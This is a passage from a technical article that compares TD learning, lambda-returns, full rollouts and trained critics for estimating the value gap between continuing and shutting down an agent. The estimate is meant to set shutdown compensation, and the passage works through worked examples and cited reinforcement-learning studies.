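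| λ | Bias if the error lasts | Bias if the error ends after three steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.53 | 9.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.28 | 17.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100.5 |

When the critic's error persists, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 removes only 8% of the bias and makes the variance almost five times as large. Looking ten steps ahead hardly helps, because the critic's error is just as large there and only the discount factor reduces its effect. Halving the bias requires λ = 0.99, which has half the variance of full returns. When the error ends after three steps, λ = 0.9 removes 73% of the bias with the same increase in variance.

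The difference is clearer in the mean squared error of an average over 20 independent pairs of returns. If the error ends early, this is 4.0 for λ = 0, 0.8 for λ = 0.9 and 5.0 for λ = 1, so an intermediate λ is much better than either extreme. If the error lasts, the best λ is about 0.98 and only reduces the mean squared error to 3.5. (With enough data, full returns win in both cases.)

The assumption of uncorrelated TD errors is optimistic. Daley and colleagues also use a more general model, in which all pairs of TD errors have the same correlation. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the variance for λ = 0.9 from 9.7 to about 26. But when they measured the variance of n-step returns in three small simulated tasks, it grew roughly in proportion to n, which is closer to the uncorrelated case.

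### One length or an average of many

A designer could also choose a single n. Daley and colleagues compare the two approaches by matching each n-step return with an average that has the same worst-case bias. For a lambda-return, the match is

λ = (1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γⁿ)

They prove that the average then has the lower variance under their model, unless the TD errors are perfectly correlated. For γ = 0.99, a ten-step return matches a λ of about 0.904. If the critic's error lasts, both give the gap a bias of 1.81, but the variance is 18.3 for the ten-step return and 10.1 for the lambda-return.

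Their experiments support the theorem. On a random walk with 19 states, they compared returns of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, each with its matching lambda-return. The lambda-return reached a lower error in all four pairs, most clearly at large step sizes, where noise matters most. They also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, on three simulated robots, and lambda-returns made learning significantly faster in seven of nine comparisons.

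For a gap, though, returns with the same worst-case bias can differ in actual bias. In the four-step pause, a four-step return skips all the states where the critic is wrong. It has no bias and a variance of 7.8, both lower than with λ = 0.9. A designer who knows how many steps the branches take to return to familiar states should therefore fix n at that number. The lambda-return is the safer choice if the length of the pause varies or is unknown.

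A lambda-return requires a prediction at every later state, which takes a lot of computation when the critic is a large neural network and the algorithm learns from stored transitions in random order. Daley and colleagues propose averaging just two n-step returns instead, for example replacing a three-step return with the average of a one-step and a six-step return. In tests on five simple video games, such averages did significantly better than the matching three-step return in one game and the matching five-step return in three games. They did no worse in the others.

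### How fast the critic learns

While the critic is still learning, the best n changes. Singh and Dayan, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, calculated exact learning curves for particular chains of states, and Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, later proved bounds for any task with rewards between −1 and 1. As in Pan and Schölkopf's setting, each phase of learning uses m new trajectories from every state. If Δ is the largest error at any state, then with probability at least 1 − p a phase of n-step updates gives

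Δ_new ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · √(3 ln(n/p)/m) + γⁿ Δ_old

The first term bounds the noise in the n rewards and grows with n. The second is the remaining part of the old error and shrinks with n.

Repeating the update lowers the bound towards a floor of √(3 ln(n/p)/m)/(1 − γ). With the values Kearns and Singh use in their plots (γ = 0.9, m = 3,000 and p = 0.1), one-step updates have a floor of 0.48, and each phase removes 10% of the remaining distance to it. Updates with 25 steps have a higher floor of 0.74, but each phase removes 93% of the distance. Kearns and Singh conclude that an algorithm should start with long returns and shorten them as the critic improves. In their experiment on a ring of five states, this decreasing schedule beat every fixed n they tested.

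The argument for starting with long returns is weaker for the gap, because Δ measures errors in single values. The untrained critic in the two-step pause has a Δ of 100, but the gap is already exact with n = 2, so longer returns would only add noise. Starting with long returns still makes sense for a shutdown routine or a final shutdown, where the branches may never reach states with similar errors.

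### Generalized advantage estimation

The lambda-return is already common in a closely related problem. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the state, in other words how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it with

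Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

By the derivation of the trace, this is G_λ − V̂(s₀). If continuing and shutting down are two actions available in the same state s₀, both advantages contain the same V̂(s₀). Subtracting one from the other gives

Â_C − Â_S = G_λ,C − G_λ,S

This is the lambda-return estimate of the gap, so any unmodified implementation of generalized advantage estimation can compute it, given a trajectory for each branch.

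Schulman and colleagues point out that the error in V̂(s₀) does not bias the policy update in their method either, because it is the same for every action and averages out. Only errors in the critic's predictions at later states cause bias. They used the estimator to train simulated robots to walk and stand up, with neural networks of more than 10,000 parameters for both the policy and the critic. For balancing a pole and walking on two legs, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best, and λ = 0 was too biased to work well. For standing up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives 0.95 as the standard setting.

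These experiments measured how well the robots moved, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the advantages. Schulman and colleagues leave open how errors in the critic translate into errors in the policy update. Their analysis does provide a useful rule that TD errors much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead have little effect on the estimate. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 17 steps. If a pause makes the robot miss a lorry that leaves 100 steps later, the TD error at the departure has a weight of only 0.2%, so the estimate depends on whether the critic's earlier values already reflect the loss.

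*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a language model trained on competition mathematics, where the only reward came at the end of a long chain of reasoning. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.6% in the critic's target, and one 1,000 steps away has almost none. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy update. This change and pre-training the critic together raised the model's score from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either one made the result worse.

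A designer can separate the two settings in the same way, using one λ to train the critic and another to compute the gap. Yuan and colleagues argue that this separation adds no bias to the policy update, whatever the critic. But their derivation removes only the prediction for the starting state. The later predictions inside the n-step returns remain, and Schulman and colleagues showed that these cause bias whenever the critic is wrong. The gap is biased for the same reason.

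### Why the best λ for a value may be wrong for a gap

Suppose that the critic's errors last along both branches and have the same mean square, E. Let ρ be the average product of the two errors divided by E, so ρ is 1 if the errors are always equal, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always opposite. The mean squared difference between them is 2E(1 − ρ). Write b for γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), the factor by which a lambda-return multiplies a lasting error. With k independent returns per branch, the mean squared errors are

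one value: E · b² + σ²/(k(1 − γ²λ²))

the gap: 2 × [(1 − ρ)E · b² + σ²/(k(1 − γ²λ²))]

The two lines differ only in the factor 1 − ρ and an overall factor of 2, which does not affect the best λ. If the errors on the two branches are unrelated, the same λ is best for estimating the gap and each value. If the errors tend to agree, there is less bias to remove from the gap, so a smaller λ is better for the gap than for either value. If they tend to be opposite, a larger λ is better for the gap.

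The effect can be large. Suppose the critic is 5 too high on the continuing branch and 4.5 too high on the shutdown branch, with σ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ten returns for each:

| | Mean squared error, λ = 0 | Mean squared error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing value | 24.6 | 5.0 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 10.1 |

A designer who tuned λ on the accuracy of the continuing value would choose a setting close to 1, and the error in the gap would be more than 20 times as large as with λ = 0.

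The same conflict arises in training a critic that cannot represent the true values. For a linear critic, which predicts a weighted sum of features of the state, Daley and colleagues bound the final error by a multiple of the smallest error any such critic could achieve. For lambda-returns the multiple works out to (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, it is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that a higher λ tightens the bound. This is a strong argument for training with a high λ if the aim is accurate values. But Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, object that choosing good actions depends on the relative order of the states' values, and a critic with a small squared error can still get the order wrong. Their objection also applies to compensation for shutdown,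 which depends on a gap between values.

In a recent experiment, a critic did no better than chance at telling whether value rose or fell between two points in the same solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the value at any point is the probability that the model will finish the solution correctly. They trained a standard critic on full returns and estimated the true change in value by having the model complete the solution 128 times from each point. The critic got the direction of the change right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. Since full returns contain no bootstrapped predictions, bias from bootstrapping cannot explain the failure.

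Wang and colleagues then built a critic that adds up a separate contribution from each step of the solution. With the policy held fixed, the share of correct signs rose only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Still, training with the new critic improved average scores by 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points on two models, and it beat the standard critic for each λ they tried in the policy update (0, 0.95 and 1). Their test compares successive points on one trajectory, many of which have similar values, and a critic might do better on the larger gap between working and a final shutdown. For a short pause, the result is a reason to test the critic directly on differences before using it to set the payment.

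## The case for full returns, and when they are worth their variance

The designer can estimate the gap without using the critic's predictions, so the critic's errors cannot affect the estimate. The designer copies the present state many times, lets half of the copies continue, shuts down the other half, and runs every copy to the end. Each of these runs is called a rollout. The estimated gap is the average return of the copies that continued minus the average return of those that were shut down. Advocates of full returns point out that this estimate is unbiased and that averaging more rollouts keeps lowering its variance, whereas averaging bootstrapped estimates leaves the critic's bias in place.

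### The break-even number of rollouts

Suppose the designer has k rollouts of each branch. Let v_full be the variance of the gap from a single pair of full returns, v_boot the variance from a single pair of bootstrapped targets, and b the bias of the bootstrapped estimate. The mean squared errors are

full returns: v_full/k

bootstrapped: b² + v_boot/k

The first is smaller than the second when

k > (v_full − v_boot)/b²

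For one-step targets, the formulas for n-step and lambda-returns give v_full = 2σ²/(1 − γ²), v_boot = 2σ² and b = γd, where d is the difference between the critic's errors on the two branches. Substituting these makes γ² cancel, which leaves

k > 2σ²/((1 − γ²)d²)

With γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and d = 2, the variance is 100.5 with full returns and 2 without them, and the squared bias is 3.92. The break-even point is 98.5/3.92 = 25.1 pairs, so full returns are better from 26 pairs on. With γ = 0.999, each full return has about ten times the variance, and full returns are better only from 251 pairs on.

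The right-hand side is the variance of a full-return gap divided by d². Full returns are therefore better once the standard deviation of their average gap falls below d, the difference between the critic's errors. If d is 0.5 instead of 2, this takes 16 times as many pairs.

When shutdown is final, only the continuing branch needs rollouts, which halves the variance, but the critic's whole error e on that branch takes the place of d:

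k > σ²/((1 − γ²)e²)

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches noisy, errors differ by 2 | 26 pairs | 251 pairs |
| Both branches noisy, errors differ by 0.5 | 403 pairs | 4,003 pairs |
| Final shutdown, error of 2 | 13 returns | 126 returns |
| Final shutdown, error of 0.5 | 202 returns | 2,002 returns |

For the same critic, the number of full returns needed can differ between the two kinds of shutdown by much more than a factor of two. If a critic is 5 too high on the continuing branch and 4.5 too high on the shutdown branch, its error in the difference between them is 0.5, and full returns need 403 pairs to beat it. If the shutdown is final, the critic's error is the whole 5, and three returns are enough.

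One-step targets take far fewer steps to collect than full returns, but this hardly changes the comparison. Even with unlimited one-step data, the squared bias of 3.92 would remain, and full returns would still be better from 26 pairs on. Lambda-returns are harder to beat. If the difference of 2 lasts for the rest of the episode, full returns become better than λ = 0.9 at 28 pairs and λ = 0.99 at 51. Full returns never match a four-step return if the difference ends after three steps, and they never match a table fitted to a large batch. The case for full returns therefore depends on errors that persist along the branches or remain after any amount of training.

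The designer does not know d in advance, but can estimate the bias by averaging the difference between the full-return gap and the one-step gap on the same rollouts. At the break-even number, the standard deviation of this average is as large as the bias, so the designer cannot yet tell whether the critic is wrong. Reducing the standard deviation to half the bias takes four times as many pairs, or 101 in the first example.

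### What a valid rollout requires

A rollout gives an unbiased estimate only if it runs to the end and follows the policy whose value the designer wants. The payment compares the agent's present policy on the continuing branch with its policy after a press, so the two groups of rollouts may need different policies and different rewards. Recorded rollouts often end too early, because a later shutdown can cut the continuing branch short.

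A physical robot can take only one branch after a press, so the designer needs a simulator, and any error in the simulator adds a bias that averaging cannot remove. Language models are easier to copy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that when a language model is working on a problem, its state is just the text so far, so feeding this text back in restores the state exactly.

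In a simulator, the designer can also expose both branches to the same random events, such as the same blocked aisles. If the noise on the two branches then has a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the gap falls to a tenth, and the number of pairs needed drops from the 403 in the table to 41.

The warehouse robot's work has no end, so the designer has to cut each rollout off at some point. If the cutoff is 500 steps, the missing rewards are worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.7. When shutdown is final, only the continuation branch is missing these rewards, so the estimated gap between continuing and shutting down is about 0.7 too small. When the robot is only paused, both branches are missing the same amount, so the gap is still right.

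Meeting the second condition can take a long time. In tests for *ProAct* (2026), a method for training language models to plan ahead, a model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds to reason about and choose each action. At that speed, 26 pairs of 500-step rollouts run one after another would take 22 to 43 hours. *ProAct* therefore uses rollouts of a policy that acts at random. But if a warehouse robot acting at random delivers a crate on one step in ten, its continuing value is 10 instead of 100, and the gap for a two-step pause is 0.2 instead of 1.99. More rollouts would reduce the variance of these estimates but would not correct the error.

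### Finite-horizon returns in video games

In the 2010s, nearly all reinforcement learning that trained neural networks to predict values relied on bootstrapping. In *TD or Not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) asked whether this reliance was justified. They compared Q-learning, using 20-step targets, to a learner that predicted the sum of actual rewards over a fixed horizon of up to 32 steps, with no bootstrapping. Both used nearly the same network and trained for 60 million steps.

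Full returns and Q-learning each scored higher in four of eight standard games. Full returns did better in all three games with a first-person view of a 3D world, such as a shooting game called Battle (35.9 kills to 32.4). Q-learning did better in four of the five Atari games, including Pong (8.9 to −4.2).

Further tests used a maze in which the agent collects health kits. When the reward became noisier, the finite-horizon learner stayed within 1% of its earlier score, while the bootstrapping methods lost much more. This is surprising if variance is the main weakness of full returns, although cutting the returns off at 32 steps also limits their variance. When Amiranashvili and colleagues instead let Q-learning's targets run to the end of the episode, its performance fell.

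They think full returns helped the network learn to interpret images because the targets were real outcomes rather than the network's estimates. To test this, they trained the lower layers of a network with either full returns or Q-learning, froze them, and retrained the top layers on Battle. When the top layers were retrained with Q-learning, the network scored 31.8 if its lower layers had been trained with full returns and 18.0 if they had been trained with Q-learning.

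The finite-horizon method did badly when the reward came at the end of an episode. In a version of the maze that ended as soon as the agent found one health kit, it scored 43.3, against 75.9 for 20-step Q-learning. With two kits, the scores were 64.0 and 75.5. Amiranashvili and colleagues explain that the final reward contributes to only one update per episode in the finite-horizon method, whereas bootstrapping carries it into every update.

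A short horizon is long enough for calculating compensation for a brief pause, but not for a final shutdown. The first 32 steps of the warehouse robot's work contain the whole gap of 1.99 for a two-step pause, but only 27.5 of the 100 that the robot would lose in a final shutdown. The game scores, like the tests on walking robots, are only indirect evidence of how accurate an estimated gap is.

### Sampled returns in place of a critic

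Full returns are now common in training language models on problems with checkable answers, where the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end. The variance of such a return is at most 0.25, however long the solution is. The difference between the returns of two branches therefore has a variance of at most 0.5. If a critic's errors on the two branches differ by 0.1, averaging full returns takes at most 51 pairs to become more accurate than the critic. The robot's rewards accumulate, so its break-even number of pairs is higher for γ = 0.999 than for γ = 0.99.

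*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The average estimates the value of the starting state from full returns alone. Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory and computation. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the idea beyond language models and matches or exceeds PPO, which uses a critic, on a set of standard benchmarks.

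GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution the same score, so it provides no value for a state halfway through, where a shutdown might occur. VinePPO estimates this value by having the model write nine further continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and uses their average reward in place of the critic's prediction. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and it beat both PPO and GRPO. Each training round took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer rounds that it reached PPO's best score in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

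Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the value estimates, using the average of 256 continuations as the true value. Between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of it. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to 65%. Nine rollouts can be this accurate only because many states lead almost certainly to success or failure. When the chance of success is 50%, the average of nine rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is far too large to measure a gap of 0.05.

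One test, which resembles the choice between continuing and shutting down, measured how often each method picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same state. PPO's critic did little better than chance for most of training, while rollouts identified the best step much more often.

### The return of critics, trained on full returns

In 2025 and 2026, several groups began using critics again, training them on full returns. Yuan and colleagues, who set λ separately for the critic and the policy update, argue that variance matters less for the critic when the only reward is a bounded score at the end. They found that the policy update still needs some bootstrapping. With λ = 1 for the critic, the model solved 41.9% of competition problems when the policy update used λ = 0.99, and 29.4% when it used λ = 1.

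*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added several other changes and scored 60 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a critic. Returning to bootstrapped targets for the critic lowered the score to 33, and leaving out the initial phase, in which the critic learns from the full returns of a fixed policy, lowered it to 11. These results show the value of full returns more clearly than the comparison with DAPO does, because VAPO also changed the policy update. By October 2026, *S3AC* (2026) was using a critic to train a model with 397 billion parameters.

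One reason to prefer full returns as targets is that bootstrapping can make a bad critic look good. Designers often judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that its predictions account for:

1 − Var(target − prediction)/Var(target)

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic with λ = 0.99, so its targets were partly its own earlier predictions. The explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was largely predicting its own output, but training remained unstable. Using the final reward as the target made training more stable and gave a realistic measure of the critic's accuracy. With this and other changes, their method used one solution per problem and matched or beat a version of GRPO that used 16, when both used the same total number of solutions.

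### How accurate these critics are

Training on full returns removes the bias of the targets, but the critic's predictions can still be biased because the network has to generalise from a limited number of noisy outcomes and may not be able to represent the true values. The difference between two of its predictions therefore lacks the guarantee of unbiasedness that comes with averaging the returns of rollouts from the state in question.

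A critic can have high explained variance against real outcomes and still estimate the gap between the shutdown and continuation values badly. In the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, even though the critic could hardly rank the next steps. A critic can score well by recognising which problems are hard, but that part of the value is the same for both branches, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

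*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern. The critics could tell successful solutions from unsuccessful ones, but within a solution their predictions stayed nearly flat while the true chance of success rose and fell sharply. The same thing happened in a simple maze game, and it got worse as the maze grew.

Part of their explanation is a property of the training loss. Every state in a solution has the same target, the final reward R. If v₁, …, v_T are the predictions and v̄ is their average, then

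average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the solution. For example, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 for a correct solution have an average loss of 0.34, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between them. This would do no harm if the critic were a table trained on unlimited data, because the total loss over many solutions is still smallest when each prediction equals the true value of its state. But neighbouring states in a solution share almost all their text, so a network receives many similar updates that push their predictions together. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training on only three well-separated states per solution. This lowered the critic's error by 36% when 30% of the way through a solution, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

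A larger network does not seem to be enough. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the full returns of a fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. All sizes had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between runs. Shan and colleagues suspect that computing some values takes more steps than a single pass through a network allows. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score had lower errors and improved with size.

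As noted earlier, a standard critic gets the direction of a change in value right only about half the time. Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and tested whether this was because the changes were too small to detect. When they counted only changes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, accuracy rose from 50.5% to only 51.2%. In one example, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.04. A critic can therefore get the sign wrong even when the change is large. However, none of these experiments included a shutdown signal, which a network may recognise more easily than a mistake in a proof.

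### Where the break-even lies in practice

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of the break-even argument. It compared GRPO and PPO at different batch sizes (trajectories per update) in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO's critic was itself trained on full returns, so the methods differed mainly in how far the policy update relied on the critic's predictions.

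They study the direction of the policy update, since common training algorithms largely ignore its length. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, so that 1 means no error in direction. Let ν be the variance of the update from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

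c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch removes the noise, but the cosine can never exceed c. If PPO has the lower noise and GRPO the better direction, setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes:

B\* = (c²_PPO · ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO · ν_PPO)/(c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

As in the formula for the gap, the numerator reflects the extra noise and the denominator reflects the bias. If c is 0.9 for PPO and 1 for GRPO, and ν is 100 and 400, GRPO has the higher cosine above about 1,180 trajectories. Wei and colleagues checked the approximation on two simulated control tasks, where its median errors in predicting the measured cosines were 0.003 and 0.015.

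The training results mostly followed the same pattern. PPO usually led with small batches, and at the largest batch size GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons on the control tasks. GRPO overtook PPO in six of seven settings when PPO bootstrapped heavily, but in only three settings when PPO gave more weight to actual returns. Longer tasks also favoured the critic, as the rise from 26 to 251 pairs would suggest. In a task where the agent swings up a pole, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 steps, 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps. These batch sizes grow much faster than the gap formula predicts for a fixed error, but the scores were measured after thousands of updates, during which both the policy and the critic changed.

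For language-model agents that work by typing commands, a critic saved computation only when the budget was small. PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 trajectories the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computing time. A designer who needs the gap only when someone presses the button may be able to run far more rollouts for one payment than a training run can for one state.

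## Whether shutdown and continuation lead to any of the same states

The number of rollouts needed to estimate the difference between the shutdown and continuation values more accurately than the critic depends on how much of the critic's error remains in that difference. This depends first on whether the two branches lead to any of the same states, because shared states let the error cancel. The branches usually share states after a pause, but never after a final shutdown. Even if a shutdown routine takes the robot down the same aisles as its normal work, the critic's predictions for the two branches still differ.

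### Final shutdown

After a final shutdown the robot visits no further states, so the two branches meet only when the episode ends. The crossing time is therefore the full length of the continuing branch. For the warehouse robot this is 100 steps on average, if a discount factor of 0.99 represents a 1% chance of ending at each step. None of the error in V_C cancels, so the estimated gap between the shutdown and continuation values includes all of it.

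Bootstrapping can still reduce the error in V_C by pooling. Suppose that 10% of the recorded trajectories continue from the button state, 10% shut down there at a known value, and 80% start elsewhere in the warehouse. Those that continue take one noisy step and then enter a stretch of 18 more, which the trajectories from elsewhere also enter. Each step's reward has a variance of 1, and there is no discounting. The first step occurs in 10% of the trajectories and each later step in 90%, so the variance of the gap under TD, multiplied by the number of trajectories n, is

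1/0.1 + 18/0.9 = 10 + 20 = 30

The full-return method can use only the trajectories that continued from the button, which gives 19/0.1 = 190.

The 18 later steps contribute 20 to TD's variance and 180 to that of full returns. Pooling divides this variance by nine because it uses nine times as many trajectories, but it cannot eliminate it, since no trajectory that shut down passes through those steps. The crossing-time theorem does not reflect this gain. With a crossing time of 19, it allows a variance of up to 2 × 19/0.1 = 380, more than twelve times the true figure. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* notes that the bound leaves out any pooling before the trajectories cross, and no other pooling occurs when shutdown is final.

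### A pause

Now suppose that the 10% that shut down instead pause for one noisy step and then enter the same 18 steps as everyone else. As in the lift example, only the first step on each branch contributes to the variance of the gap:

1/0.1 + 1/0.1 = 20

With full returns it is 190 + 190 = 380.

The two kinds of shutdown therefore need different data. With 1,000 trajectories, 100 of which continue from the button, the variance of TD's gap for a final shutdown is 30/1,000 = 0.03. Another 7,200 trajectories from elsewhere would lower it to 1/100 + 18/8,100, or about 0.012, even though none of them goes near the button. For a pause, the same extra data would leave the variance at 0.02. Only more data on the first step after a press, or after a decision not to press, would lower it.

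The two branches of a pause can visit the same states at different times. On a fixed route, a robot that pauses for one step stays one step behind until the route is finished, but it passes through the same states as it would have without the pause. Cheikhi and Russo count two trajectories as crossing once either reaches a state that the other has already visited. In one of their examples, trajectories cross after two steps although they are never in the same state at the same time before the end. If the robot's state included a clock, the branches would no longer share these states, because the delayed robot would reach every shelf at a different time and each combination of shelf and time would be a separate state. The designer should therefore leave the clock out unless the time affects later rewards, as it does when there is a deadline.

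### A shutdown routine

If a shutdown routine and normal work both take the robot to a place m after one step, the difference between the targets is

r_C − r_S + γ(V(m) − V′(m))

where V′ is the predicted return under the routine's reward. The two predictions stand for different quantities, such as 100 for a working robot and 9.6 for one on its way to the parking bay, so they do not cancel. Nor is there any reason for their errors to match, since a table has separate entries for the working robot and the parking robot. (If the robot goes back to its old work after parking, the routine is in effect a long pause, and the branches can meet once it is over.)

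Suppose for now that only the rewards are random, and that the 10% of trajectories with a press take five noisy steps to reach the bay. No other trajectories run the routine, so V_S has a variance of 5/0.1 = 50 under either method. Adding this to the variance of V_C gives 80 for TD and 240 for full returns. The table also shows what happens if the stretch of normal work is ten times as long:

| Kind of shutdown | TD, 18 later steps | Full returns, 18 later steps | TD, 180 later steps | Full returns, 180 later steps |
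|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final shutdown | 30 | 190 | 210 | 1,810 |
| Pause of one step | 20 | 380 | 20 | 3,620 |
| Routine of five steps | 80 | 240 | 260 | 1,860 |

The length of the work has no effect on TD's variance only when the shutdown is a pause. When the shutdown is final, TD's variance grows with the length of the work, as the variance of full returns does, and is always at least a ninth as large.

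The branches of a shutdown routine do still share the physical world. If an aisle is often blocked, it is blocked for a working robot and a parking robot alike. The proof of the variance formula shows how much this helps. Without discounting, the sampling error at a state x has two parts, one from the rewards and one from the estimated transitions:

δ(x) = (r̂(x) − r(x)) + Σ_y (P̂(y|x) − P(y|x)) V(y)

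P(y|x) is the probability that y follows x, r(x) is the average reward at x, and the hats mark estimates. The error under the routine has the same form, with r′ and V′. If both calculations use the same estimated transitions, and both branches visit x equally often, subtracting one error from the other leaves the two reward errors and

Σ_y (P̂(y|x) − P(y|x)) (V(y) − V′(y))

The errors in the probabilities add up to zero, so they have no effect if V − V′ is the same for every possible next state. They cancel to the extent that the difference in value between any two next states is the same under both rewards.

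For example, suppose an aisle is clear half the time. Continuing is worth 100 if the aisle is clear and 90 if it is blocked, while the shutdown routine is worth 10 if it is clear and 8 if it is blocked. If the critic estimates the chance of a clear aisle as 0.6, V_C is 1 too high and V_S is 0.2 too high, so the gap between them is 0.8 too high. If a blockage lowered the value of the routine by 10 as well, both estimates would be 1 too high and the gap would be correct. If a blockage instead raised the value of the routine by 2, perhaps because it sent the robot to a nearer bay, the errors would have opposite signs and the gap would be 1.2 too high.

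Ordinary one-step learning does not share transitions between entries, because it updates each entry only from the robot's experience under that entry's own reward. To share them, the designer has to store the transitions and evaluate each one under both rewards. This is valid because the result of an action doesn't depend on the reward, but it helps only where the working policy and the parking policy take the same action. If one turns left at a junction and the other turns right, their errors there are unrelated.

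### What the state records

The designer partly controls whether the branches meet by choosing what the state includes. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate this choice with a website that has 100 versions of its front page. Each visitor sees one version at random, some click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy. TD estimates a version's value by multiplying its click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from visitors to all 100 versions. This estimate is biased if the version affects purchases after the click. Recording the version in the checkout state removes the bias, but then the versions share no data and TD does no better than full returns. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an algorithm that learns its own representation should balance this bias against data sharing.

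The robot's designer faces the same choice with a flag that stays on for the rest of the episode after a pause. In the example with a one-step pause, only 10% of the trajectories would then supply data on the 18 later steps with the flag on. The two values would have no noise in common, and the variance of the gap under TD would be

(1/0.1 + 18/0.9) + 19/0.1 = 30 + 190 = 220

This is eleven times the variance without the flag. If the state also recorded where each trajectory began, the 80% from elsewhere would be useless too, and the variance would rise to 380, the same as with full returns.

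Without the flag, however, the estimate is biased if the pause changes anything later. Suppose that a working step earns 1 on average and a paused step earns nothing, and that the pause also makes a crate late, which costs c on the last step. The true gap is 1 + c. A table without the flag has one set of entries for the later steps, so both branches lead to the same prediction and the estimated gap stays at 1 however much data there is. The mean squared errors are

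without the flag: c² + 20/n

with the flag: 220/n

The flag is worth including once the number of trajectories, n, exceeds 200/c², where c is the penalty for the late crate. This threshold is 8 trajectories for a penalty of 5, 800 for a penalty of 0.5, and 20,000 for a penalty of 0.1.

Checking the critic against the robot's average performance would not reveal the bias. Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) prove in *Abstract Reward Processes* that merging states in any way leaves a policy's expected return unchanged, provided that the merged transitions and rewards are averages over that policy's own behaviour. In the example where a tenth of the trajectories lose 5, the table without the flag spreads the loss over all of them, so each appears to lose 0.5. This leaves the average correct but makes the gap wrong by 5.

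An omitted variable can do even more damage when its effects build up over many steps. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, solves a case in which an agent steadies one quantity while a second, unobserved quantity keeps disturbing it. The critic has the correct quadratic form, but at the agent's best available policy its curvature is 16.7 instead of 1.11. The hidden quantity creates new deviations as the agent removes old ones, so a deviation seems to persist from one step to the next. One-step bootstrapping extends this persistence indefinitely. It multiplies the penalty for a single step by 1/(1 − βρ²), where β is the discount factor and ρ is the correlation between successive observations. This factor is very large when both are near 1. The average update then pushes the agent away from its best policy, towards one with a 35% higher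 penalty.

In Gözel's analysis, looking further ahead before bootstrapping removed the problem, but giving the agent a memory did not help in the accompanying neural network experiments. For the late crate, a longer return helps only if it reaches the cost, which comes with the 19th reward. A lambda-return with λ = 0.95 gives that reward a weight of 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.4, so with a cost of 5 the estimated gap is about 3 instead of the correct 6.

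### Testing for an omission

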